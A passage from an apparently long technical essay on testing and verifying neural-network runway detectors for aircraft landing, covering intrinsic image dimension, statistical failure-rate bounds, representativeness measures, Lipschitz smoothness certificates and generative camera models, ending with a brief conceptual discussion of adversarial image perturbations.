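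Balestriero and colleagues anticipated part of this. They built a data set that lies on a single curve, so one number describes each point, and found that the hull still needed exponentially many examples, because the curve bends through many dimensions and the hull depends on the smallest flat region that contains it. *Over-parameterization (2022)* also reports that test images lie outside the hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions, but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited". According to *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022), an image outside the hull need not count as out-of-distribution. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says both sides are probably right, since a prediction can interpolate along the curved surface the data lie on and still extrapolate by the hull definition.

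If so, a developer might have reason to trust the detector on untested images that lie close to training images in the learned space. But the network itself creates that space. A detector that ignores the difference between a runway and a parallel taxiway would place their images close together because of that error. Closeness to training images is therefore useful evidence only if someone has separately checked that the network keeps apart the images it needs to distinguish.

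### Most arrays are noise that no camera produces

Nearly all of the 10^14,981,179 arrays look like television static. No camera on an approach will ever produce them, so nobody needs to test them. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how much smaller the set of real images might be. The *intrinsic dimension* of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe it. For example, a photograph of a rigid object that can only turn about one axis has thousands of pixel values, but if nothing else changes, one angle describes it.

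The usual estimates rely on distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d, so when d is large, most neighbours are at nearly the same distance. In the simplest version, the estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(T₂/T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest image. If the second is typically 3% farther than the first, the estimate is about 34.

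Pope and colleagues estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. Each image had 150,528 values at the size they used. They checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator. They let only ten of the generator's inputs vary, and the estimates were near ten.

They also tested which dimension matters for learning. They trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart on generated images with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. The networks needed more examples to reach a given error when more inputs varied. With the free inputs held at 128, enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels on a side hardly changed the number of examples needed. This seriously weakens any version of the objection that relies on the pixel count, since a sharper camera multiplies the possible arrays without necessarily making the task harder to learn.

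It remains uncertain how small the intrinsic dimension is. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, estimated it at about 130 for MNIST using diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. They argue that methods without a generative model give values that are too low for images, but admit that their own estimates depend strongly on the network they use. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites similar work that found 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling* (2021) used another kind of generative model and estimated about 2,700 dimensions for small pictures of faces, close to the 3,072 values each picture contains. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance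 and angle*, combined distances with the angles between neighbours.

| Images | Estimated dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 7 to 13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | 12 to 20 | Huang and colleagues |
| MNIST, all digits | about 130 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| CelebA faces | 9 to 26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CelebA faces, 32 by 32 pixels | about 2,700 | *Spread Flows for Manifold Modelling* |
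| ImageNet, all classes | 26 to 43 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet, koalas and butterflies | 21 to 59 | Huang and colleagues |

Even a change in contrast can change the result. When Huang and colleagues gave all their koala pictures the same average brightness and contrast, one of their estimates rose from 25 to 72 and another from 45 to 70.

Noise is a deeper problem. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* that data with random noise in every value strictly have as many dimensions as the whole space, which makes the question of the data's dimension partly ill-defined. When they added noise to points on a six-dimensional surface in an eleven-dimensional space, their estimate rose from 6.1 to 8.5. A real camera adds some noise to each of its 6,220,800 values. An estimate of 30 therefore has to mean something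 like 30 dimensions when variation below a certain size is ignored, which is reasonable only if that variation doesn't affect the model's output.

None of these figures is for runway images. Even if the reply succeeds completely and 30 variables describe every image that the camera will produce, ten intervals per variable still give 10³⁰ cells. Testing one image from each cell would take about 30 trillion years at a billion images a second. If six of the variables are the pose, every pose cell contains 10²⁴ of these finer cells. The developer also couldn't list the empty cells, because the methods estimate the number of variables without identifying them.

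The noise reply reduces the exponent from 15 million to perhaps 30, but covering the images remains impossible. It does show that good average performance may not require covering them. ImageNet has about a million training images, which can occupy at most a million of at least 10²⁶ cells, yet the best network that Pope and colleagues list classified 88.55% of test images correctly.

### Estimating a failure rate in any number of dimensions

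A better reply is based on the kind of test that produced that accuracy figure. A developer can estimate how often a model fails by testing it on approaches drawn at random from those the aircraft will fly, without having to test the model in every region of pixel space.

Suppose the model fails on a share θ of all approaches. The chance that n independent approaches contain no failure is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is about e^(−nθ) when θ is small. This equals 5% when nθ = ln 20, or about 3. After n approaches without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that θ is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For example, 3,000 approaches without a failure give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000.

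This derivation does not use the number of pixels, the intrinsic dimension or the number of cells. If the sampling is sound, the fact that the 3,000 approaches contain a negligible share of all possible images does not imply that they provide little evidence.

If one of the approaches contains a failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs roughly 4,750 approaches to get back to 1 in 1,000. If the developer then retrains the model to correct the failure, the old approaches no longer count as a fresh sample, because they have influenced the model. Aviation also requires failure rates far lower than 1 in 1,000 for functions whose failure would be dangerous.

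It also isn't really a defence of parameter coverage, since it depends entirely on the random draw. A developer who renders one convenient image for each cell has no random sample. Cells can still help if the developer draws images at random within them. Let wᵢ be the share of real approaches that fall in cell i, and θᵢ the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is then w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, and the developer can estimate each term separately.

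An average failure rate can hide a cell with a much higher one. Suppose 95% of approaches are routine and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, while the other 5% are unusual and it fails on 1 in 100. Overall, it fails on about 6 in 10,000, which is below 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 approaches has about a 17% chance of containing no failures, and the developer's claim about the average would then be correct. But a crew on an unusual approach would still face a risk 100 times higher than on a routine one, and completeness is meant to reduce that risk.

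### Frames, approaches and runways

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but images from the same video are highly dependent. An airliner at 140 knots covers LARD's last three nautical miles in about 77 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second records about 2,300 images in that time, or more than 4,000 over two landings. If we counted each frame as a trial, two landings without a failure would wrongly appear to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

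Throughout one landing, the runway, the weather, the sun and the dirt on the lens stay almost the same. In the notation above, p changes while e hardly does. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. With m frames per approach and a correlation ρ between the results of frames from the same approach, N frames are worth about N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Take 3,000 frames from 100 approaches, 30 from each:

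| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Nobody can measure ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count approaches and treat an approach as failed if the model makes a dangerous error at any point.

Even separate approaches may not be independent trials. If a detector fails because of features peculiar to certain runways, such as worn paint or a parallel road, then 3,000 landings at ten single-runway airports are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. From ten trials without a failure, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails on fewer than about 26% of runways. Similarly, if a detector had a perfect score on LARD's 2,221 synthetic test images, its error rate would seem to be below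 about 0.14% when each image is counted as a trial. Those images show only 79 runways, however, and if we count runways instead and assume they are a random sample, the limit is a failure on about 4% of runways.

### Does the sample match real operations?

The other premise is that the sample is representative of real approaches. Two recent studies propose ways to measure representativeness. Neither uses images.

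Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data with a target distribution one parameter at a time. They divide the parameter's range into bins and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)),

where P(i) is the share of the data that should fall in bin i and Q(i) is the share that does. D is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The team rates values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but presents these limits as engineering guidance, since EASA sets none.

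The team first tried the chi-square test that EASA suggests, but it was useless on the very large data sets from their collision-avoidance simulations. With so many rows, the test rejects a distribution that differs even trivially from the target. It rejected the time to closest approach, whose distribution was almost exactly uniform, as the team wanted. They therefore added a second measure, Cramér's V, which here is the square root of the ratio of chi-square to the number of rows, so it doesn't grow with the size of the data set.

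| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Bearing of the intruder | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |

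Relative altitude is the clearest case. The data reach nearly 90% of the bins, but most data points lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in both directions. Data can therefore have high coverage of even a single parameter and still have badly wrong proportions. A failure rate measured on such data would apply to a different mixture of encounters.

The scores warrant some caution. D is infinite if a bin that should contain data has none, so the team gives each empty bin a share of one in a million. If the target is uniform over 100 bins and the data are spread evenly over the non-empty ones, seven empty bins are enough for a "fail", but four would be enough if the share were one in a billion. The targets are also expert guesses. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that relative altitude fails partly because they chose a broad normal distribution,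 whereas real encounters cluster at small altitude differences.

Like EASA's tests, checking parameters one at a time can miss wrong combinations. If half of all approaches are at night and half are on wet runways, independently of each other, a data set of half wet nights and half dry days matches the distribution of each parameter exactly. Yet it contains no dry nights or wet days, which make up half of real approaches. Stefani and colleagues leave the joint distribution outside the scope of their study, apart from the separate check for completeness, and they assume independence between data sets without testing it.

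Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, deal with combinations directly, and with the awkward fact that nobody knows the true operating distribution. The team, at the University of Warwick, works on road vehicles. It starts from a prior guess yₖ for how often each combination k occurs, together with a strength n₀, which is the number of observations that the guess is worth. After n real observations, of which nₖ fall in combination k, the estimated share is

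(n₀yₖ + nₖ)/(n₀ + n).

Because the right strength is also uncertain, the team tries a range of values for n₀ and reports the range of results. Suppose experts guess that 2% of approaches have a certain combination of conditions, and 100 recorded approaches contain none. With n₀ between 5 and 20, the estimated share lies between about 0.1% and 0.3%. This range reflects how little 100 approaches reveal about rare conditions.

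The team then compares these estimates with the shares in the test set using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all combinations. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, including model failure. If the distance is δ, the failure rate in operation can exceed the rate under the test distribution by at most δ.

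In the team's example, five yes-or-no factors such as weather and time of day give 32 combinations, and a synthetic set of 1,600 scenarios comes out at a distance of 0.0011 to 0.0045. This close match appears to be built into the example. The team deliberately oversampled difficult conditions, giving adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight, for example. Applying these weights to the paper's baseline frequencies should move the test set a distance of about 0.11, more than 20 times the reported figure. The reported distance also roughly doubles each time n₀ doubles, which we would expect if the "real" observations had the same proportions as the test set and only the prior made the two differ. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not that a realistic test set would pass.

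Even a distance of 0.0045 between the test and operational distributions would be large compared with the failure-rate bound from the rule of three. After 3,000 failure-free approaches, a developer could claim a failure rate below 0.1% for the test distribution, but only below 0.55% in operation. The method also treats scenarios as independent, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave correlated scenarios to future work.

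The guarantee is also harder to apply to images, because it holds only if the distance covers everything that affects the model. A distance over 32 combinations, or over 4,096 pose cells, can be zero even when the scenery in the test set is entirely different from the scenery in service. In terms of g(p, e), both methods compare distributions of p. They would also have to compare distributions of e, and nobody has listed what e includes.

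Random sampling from real flights avoids the need for a list. If a developer picks recorded approaches at random from an airline's operations, the images will include towns, shadows and dirty lenses in their natural proportions, whether or not anyone has thought of them. That is an advantage over any set of rendered images, though only for the airports, seasons and cameras in the recordings. It also requires many recordings. If each of LARD's 103 real frames came from a different landing and the landings were a random sample, even a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 3%.

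## Smoothness: inferring untested images from tested ones

Random sampling supports a claim about the average approach, but not about whether the model works at a particular untested pose. Smoothness might support that second kind of claim. If a small change in conditions can cause only a small change in the model's error, each test also limits the error at every nearby pose. A cell small enough for that limit to be useful would then need only one test.

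### From tested poses to the poses between them

A function h has a *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|h(p) − h(q)| ≤ L · |p − q| for all p and q.

For example, a road that is nowhere steeper than 10% has a constant of 0.1, so two points 50 metres apart along it differ in height by at most 5 metres.

Let E(p) be the size of the model's error at pose p, such as the distance between the true and the estimated position. Suppose that E has the constant L and that q is the nearest pose the developer tested. Then

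E(p) ≤ E(q) + |E(p) − E(q)| ≤ E(q) + L · |p − q|.

The error at an untested pose is at most the error at the nearest tested pose plus the constant times the distance between them.

We can apply this to LARD's six parameters by scaling each range to run from 0 to 1, cutting it into n equal intervals and testing the centre of every cell. The corners of the cells are the farthest points from any test, at a distance of √6/(2n). Suppose the largest error in any test is 2 metres, and the error can change by at most 20 metres per unit of distance.

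| Intervals per parameter | Tests | Farthest distance from a test | Limit on the error everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.306 | 8.1 m |
| 9 | 531,441 | 0.136 | 4.7 m |
| 17 | 24,137,569 | 0.072 | 3.4 m |

Unlike a coverage figure, the last column applies to every pose in the domain. The developer can also use it to justify a particular cell width, which is otherwise a matter of judgement. However, halving the margin above 2 metres takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many tests.

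The calculation assumes that only the pose changes, with e held fixed in x = g(p, e). If the scenery also differs between the tested and untested images, the distance |p − q| does not measure that difference.

The Lipschitz condition also doesn't work directly for yes-or-no answers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier's answer jumps at the boundary between two classes, so no classifier that ever changes its answer has a Lipschitz constant. The condition has to apply to the score that determines the answer. If a detector reports a runway whenever its score exceeds 0.5, and its score at a tested pose is 0.9, then it also reports one at every pose less than 0.4/L away.

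### Smoothness in pixel space

The model's output depends on the pose through two steps, the camera and the network. If the camera step has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the network has Lipschitz constant L₂, the two steps together have a Lipschitz constant of at most L₁ × L₂.

Most of the research concerns L₂ alone. It began with adversarial inputs, which show that ordinary networks can change their answer after an alteration too small to see. One aim of this research is to compute a *certified radius*, a distance in pixel space within which the answer cannot change. Brau and colleagues give the formula for a classifier whose scores have the constant L:

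radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, the radius is about 0.5. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that the network's answer is stable. If the network is wrong about an image, it gives the same wrong answer for every image within the radius.

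These radii are tiny compared with ordinary changes in an image. A slight change in exposure can shift every value in a full-HD image by 5 grey levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, each value changes by 0.0196, so the distance between the two images is 0.0196 × √6,220,800, or about 49. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their headline result is for a radius of 1, where the share of ImageNet pictures both classified correctly and certified improved by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Spread evenly over a full-HD image, a distance of 1 is a change of about a tenth of a grey level in each value.

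Shrinking the image reduces this distance, but not enough. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the same change in exposure still moves the image a distance of 7.6.

Randomized smoothing, another way to obtain certificates, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for radii from 0.5 to 3.0, but measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values. One of the earlier methods in its comparison certified 69.8% of 32-by-32-pixel photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0. By that measure, changing every pixel value in such a photograph by 5 grey levels is a distance of 60, and in a full-HD image about 122,000.

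Larger radii wouldn't solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what matters on an approach. With a full-HD camera and a 60-degree field of view, a runway 6,000 metres away covers about 320 pixels. Replacing them all with grass 50 grey levels darker would change the image by a pixel distance of only about 6, much less than slightly brightening the whole picture would. A detector whose answer stayed constant within a distance of 49 would have to give the same answer with and without the runway.

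Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make a related criticism in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. Many real effects, such as a turn of the camera, vary in only a few ways, and a limit on pixel changes doesn't capture that structure.

In the camera step, small changes in yaw alter the image so much that a grid of tests would need very fine spacing. With the full-HD camera, a yaw of about 0.034 degrees shifts the centre of the picture by one pixel. This shift changes each value along an edge with a contrast of 50 grey levels by about 0.2. If only 10,000 of the 6.2 million values lie on such edges, the image moves a distance of about 570 per degree of yaw. To keep every image within a distance of 1 from a tested one, the developer would need a test every 0.0035 degrees. That is nearly 14,000 yaw angles across LARD 2.0's range for each combination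 of the other five parameters.

However, the product L₁ × L₂ is a worst case. It allows for a network that responds as strongly as possible to the changes that a turning camera produces. A good network may respond very little to most of them, which would make the whole chain much smoother than in the worst case.

### Bounding the constant or estimating it

The guarantee requires an upper limit on the constant. For a network, the easy way to get one is to multiply the constants of its layers, which Brau and colleagues call overly pessimistic. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a limit of about 640 million, even if the network as a whole is far smoother. Hu and colleagues, among others, therefore design every layer to have a constant of 1, which keeps the product at 1 but restricts the design. Attention, a standard component of recent vision models, has no simple Lipschitz limit.

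A developer can also search for places where the output changes quickly. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) estimates constants around individual images and notes that, for networks trained to resist small alterations, these can be much smaller than the global constant. But a search that finds a slope of 3 shows only that the constant is at least 3. The search may have missed a steeper place, where the model's output would be most likely to differ from what the developer expects.

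Sampling the poses more finely doesn't remove this gap. If the error rises sharply between two tested poses and falls again before the second, the test results still look smooth. A developer who estimates the constant from these results, then uses it to extend them to untested poses, has assumed that no such rise exists.

### Two theorems and what they assume

The closest theoretical counterpart to parameter cells comes from Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010). They divide the space of labelled examples into K cells. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if the trained model's loss, a number measuring how wrong it is, differs by at most ε between a training example and any other example in the same cell. If the loss never exceeds B and the n training examples are independent draws from the operating distribution, then with probability 1 − δ the average loss in operation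 differs from the average loss in training by at most

ε + B · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The square-root term is 0.63 with K = 4,096 cells, LARD's 14,433 synthetic training images, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 57 million images. LARD's images also come from only 32 runways, so they are far from independent.

The larger difficulty is ε, because Xu and Mannor's cells divide labelled images, whereas a pose cell groups images that may look nothing alike. If the detector finds the runway in one training image of a pose cell but would miss it in another image of that cell, ε is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The theorem needs something close to homogeneity within cells as a premise and does not show that pose cells have it.

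Smaller cells in pixel space would reduce ε but increase K. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes this trade-off and concludes that such bounds are generally not tight. In the worst case, K grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out for a closely related bound. Splitting each pixel value's range in two would already give 2^6,220,800 cells. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces the dependence on K by using the data themselves, which should help if the images fall into relatively few cells. The result still limits only the average loss.

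A second theorem concerns whether a network can be both smooth and accurate. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) explains that if two nearly identical images belong to different classes, a classifier that gets both right must change its score steeply between them. Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that images of different classes lie well apart in standard image collections, so such steep changes are not needed there.

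Their proof for two classes is short. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each image x the score

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative image − distance to the nearest positive image) / (2r),

and call x positive if the score is above zero. Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so f has a constant of at most 1/r. On a positive image the score is at least 1. An alteration smaller than r therefore can't bring it down to zero.

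However, computing this score exactly would require every possible image of both classes, not just a training set. The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that robust classifiers that also work on new images are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data is very important.

It also isn't clear that runway images are separated in a useful way. Yang and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any single pixel value. By that measure, erasing the runway in the earlier example is a change of 50 grey levels and brightening the picture is a change of 5, so erasing the runway counts as the larger change, as it should. But shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can also change a value at a sharp edge by 50, even though the runway is still in plain view. The distance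 between "runway" and "no runway" images also shrinks towards zero as the runway recedes or haze reduces its contrast. Separation holds for digits and dog breeds partly because people don't collect pictures that are halfway between two classes. An approach does produce such pictures, because the runway is too faint to see at first and gradually becomes visible.

### Verifying a generated camera

Several teams avoid both pixel distance and a single constant by building a second network to stand in for the camera. It takes the conditions as input and produces an image, which they feed into the network they want to check. The combined network has only a few inputs. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, can then cover every value in a cell instead of just its centre.

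Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies images to a network, which estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading error. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The team proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator along 200 metres of one runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
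2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from the originals. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two *latent variables*, extra numbers meant to account for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
3. They trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the first, and joined it to the controller.
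4. They divided position and heading into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells, and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle possible anywhere in each cell, for all allowed latent values.
5. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this to see whether it could ever leave the runway.

The analysis shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the runway's edges, provided the heading error is fairly small. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline and within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis couldn't rule out the aircraft leaving the runway when it starts near an edge and points outwards.

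This is a much stronger result than parameter coverage, because it leaves no pose inside a verified cell untested. The images are very simple, though. Cai, Fan and Bak note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that the originals were colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels. Each image went from 216,000 values to 128. Katz and colleagues also restricted the latent variables to 80% of their range because the generator produced odd-looking images near the ends.

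A geometric camera model needs no training images. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the runway as two lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and the image as 16 by 16 pixels that are either black or white. Hand-set weights compute whether a projected line crosses any of a pixel's four edges. This takes 68 units for each pairing of pixel and line, or 34,816 in all, while the controller that receives the image has only two layers of 128 units.

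Perspective requires dividing by distance, which a network of this type cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the picture, and divide this space into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. They first calculated how far the controller's output could vary within a cube before the aircraft might enter a chosen unsafe region, then used a verifier to check whether the output stays within that limit. They report that it does. Verification took 76 seconds per cube on average, so all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. The safety analysis covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

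The GAN reduces e in g(p, e) to two numbers, and the geometric model removes it, so the geometric model's images contain no grass, shadow or sensor noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of noise and the growth in computation with the number of pixels as limitations.

### A grid of runway poses with a certified error

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) combines a geometric camera with the grid argument from the start of this section. Its network estimates the camera's pose from a black-and-white image, 640 by 480 pixels, of a small model of runway markings made up of 19 shapes. The camera is 1.2 to 4 metres from the model.

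The team tested the network on a grid of more than 5.7 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. Between a grid pose and a nearby untested one, the estimate can move by at most L times the distance, where L is the constant of the whole chain, and the true pose moves by the distance itself. The error therefore grows by at most (L + 1) times the distance. The largest error on the grid was 1,963 mm. With a distance of 50 mm and L = 0.3976, the certified limit on the position error is

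1,963.3 + 50 × (0.3976 + 1) = 2,033.2 mm.

Using smoothness to cover untested images adds only 3.6% to the worst error found in testing. The network is the weak part, since an error of two metres is large when the markings are at most about four metres away. The median error was much smaller, at 128 mm.

The value of L is doubtful. It is the product of 0.3976 for the network and 1 for the camera model, and Santa Cruz and colleagues set the second number without deriving it. Strictly, a camera model that produces black-and-white images has no Lipschitz constant unless the image never changes, because an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a pixel from black to white and change the image by 1. The team describes its camera model as turning continuous poses into discrete images, but its proof treats the model as Lipschitz continuous.

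A limit on how many pixels differ between the image at a pose and the image at its nearest grid pose would be enough to repair the proof. The distance between two black-and-white images is the square root of the number of differing pixels, so a constant of 1 per mm across 50 mm allows a distance of 50, or 2,500 differing pixels. The images may well stay within that limit for markings this small.

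But a constant of 0.40 for the whole chain is also too low for an accurate estimator, so the true constant must be higher. At 0.40, if the camera moved 2,800 mm, from the nearest distance to the farthest, the estimate could change by only about 1,100 mm, and typical errors would be much larger than 128 mm. Each additional 1.0 in the constant would add 50 mm to the limit, which is small compared with two metres but would matter a great deal for a network accurate enough to land an aircraft.

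### Adding scenery and lighting

More recent camera models are meant to include some of what the geometric ones leave out. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a scene made of many soft, coloured blobs, known as Gaussian splats. For a given range of camera movement, its algorithm computes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and every image the scene could produce in that range lies within those limits. In principle, a developer could do this for the surroundings of a real airport, but the limits would apply only to the airport as it looked when it was recorded.

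Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the GAN's unexplained latent variables with physical quantities such as lighting. A range of latent values then corresponds to a stated range of conditions, so the variables are much more like operating parameters. On the taxiing images, their generator matched the simulator's pictures more closely than Katz and colleagues' generator did, with about the same number of parameters.

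They tested verification on a car that has to brake before an obstacle, dividing the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On grey images from an earlier GAN, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe trajectory in each of the other 3,464. Cai, Fan and Bak's method had left 3,868 cells undecided. On colour images from the new generator, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they hadn't yet analysed.

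| Method | Image | Region examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | 16,384 cells of position and heading | Stays on the runway from a large region of starting states |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16 × 16, black and white | 4,096 cubes of runway position in the image | Avoids one unsafe region |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | 640 × 480, black and white | Over 5.7 million grid poses and the poses between them | Position error at most 2,033 mm, if the constants are right |
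| Akinwande and colleagues, GAN | 32 × 32, grey | 10,000 cells of distance and speed | 6,536 safe, 3,464 with failures |
| Akinwande and colleagues, new generator | 32 × 32, colour | 10,000 cells of distance and speed | 4,677 safe, 3,498 with failures, 1,825 open |

The grey benchmark took 1,043 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor. Verification speed also depends on the network. Within about 10 hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a small convolutional network but only 10 for a larger one that uses attention. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so a developer may have to choose between better performance and easier verification.

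### Shadows and objects in the way

All of these methods work best when the image changes gradually. In principle, they can still handle a shadow that moves across the threshold with the sun, because each pixel averages the light over a small area and so darkens over a short interval rather than instantly. The constant is very large over that interval, but a verifier can divide the interval into smaller ones if sun angle is an input and the camera model draws the shadow correctly.

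A lorry parked beside the runway is different, because no series of intermediate conditions connects "lorry" to "no lorry". The developer has to think of lorries beforehand and verify both cases separately. Santa Cruz and colleagues allow a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image, but state that a large object in front of the markings or a general change in lighting can exceed the limit. In Akinwande and colleagues' generator, the vehicle's state determines the geometry of the scene and the latent variables adjust its appearance, so it has no input for a new object that blocks the view.

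### Generated images and real ones

Every verified result above applies only to images that the camera model can produce. Katz and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They measured how well their generator matched its training data by finding the generated image closest to each training image. Akinwande and colleagues report that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Both teams compared generated images with simulated ones, so even a perfect match would not account for differences between the simulator and a real airport.

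Smoothness can also extend the guarantee from generated images to real ones. If a real image is at a distance D from some generated image, the network's outputs for the two differ by at most L₂ × D. But this bound depends on the same pixel distances that made certified radii so unhelpful. Akinwande and colleagues' best taxiing generator has a typical error of 0.032 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a distance of about 0.36 for 128 pixels, which a smooth network might tolerate. The same error per value in a full-HD image would be a distance of about 80. The small images in these studies therefore make it easier both to run the verifier and to argue that its results apply to real images.

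The alternative is to check the camera model statistically. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a simplified probabilistic model of how the whole system moves from state to state, verifies that model, and tests whether it still fits in a new environment. In both case studies, the model allowed for every trajectory the actual system followed. The paper also calls the soundness of photorealistic scene models, including Gaussian splats, an open question.

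For a landing system, a developer could draw real approaches at random and check whether the network's outputs stay within the limits computed for their cells. By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without an exception would put the share that break the limits below 0.1%. But 3,000 approaches without a network failure would put the failure rate below 0.1% too, with no verification. In practice, verification mainly helps engineers find where the network is weak. They can use the 3,464 braking cells with failures to decide which distances and speeds to examine first, whereas a test set with one safe example in each of those cells would have counted as full coverage.

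## Adversarial inputs within covered conditions

Research on smooth networks began with *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model err. With images, researchers usually allow each pixel value to change by a few grey levels, which people rarely notice. These inputs are a problem for parameter coverage because the altered image stays in the same cell as the original.

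### A changed image in the same cell

Adversarial inputs differ from other difficult images because they are chosen to exploit a particular model. Sensor noise also changes many values slightly, but at random. Rare weather changes an image a great deal, and the developer can declare it as an operating parameter or exclude it from the ODD. Unlike out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial inputs can look just like the training images. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests a runway-corner detector trained on LARD 2.0 against ordinary disturbances that were not chosen to exploit it. It uses changes in roll and contrast to represent banking, turbulence, cloud and glare.

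In the notation x = g(p, e), an attacker who alters the finished image adds a small change δ, so the model receives g(p, e) + δ. An attacker who puts an object in the scene changes e. Neither attack changes the pose p, so the coverage figure stays the same.

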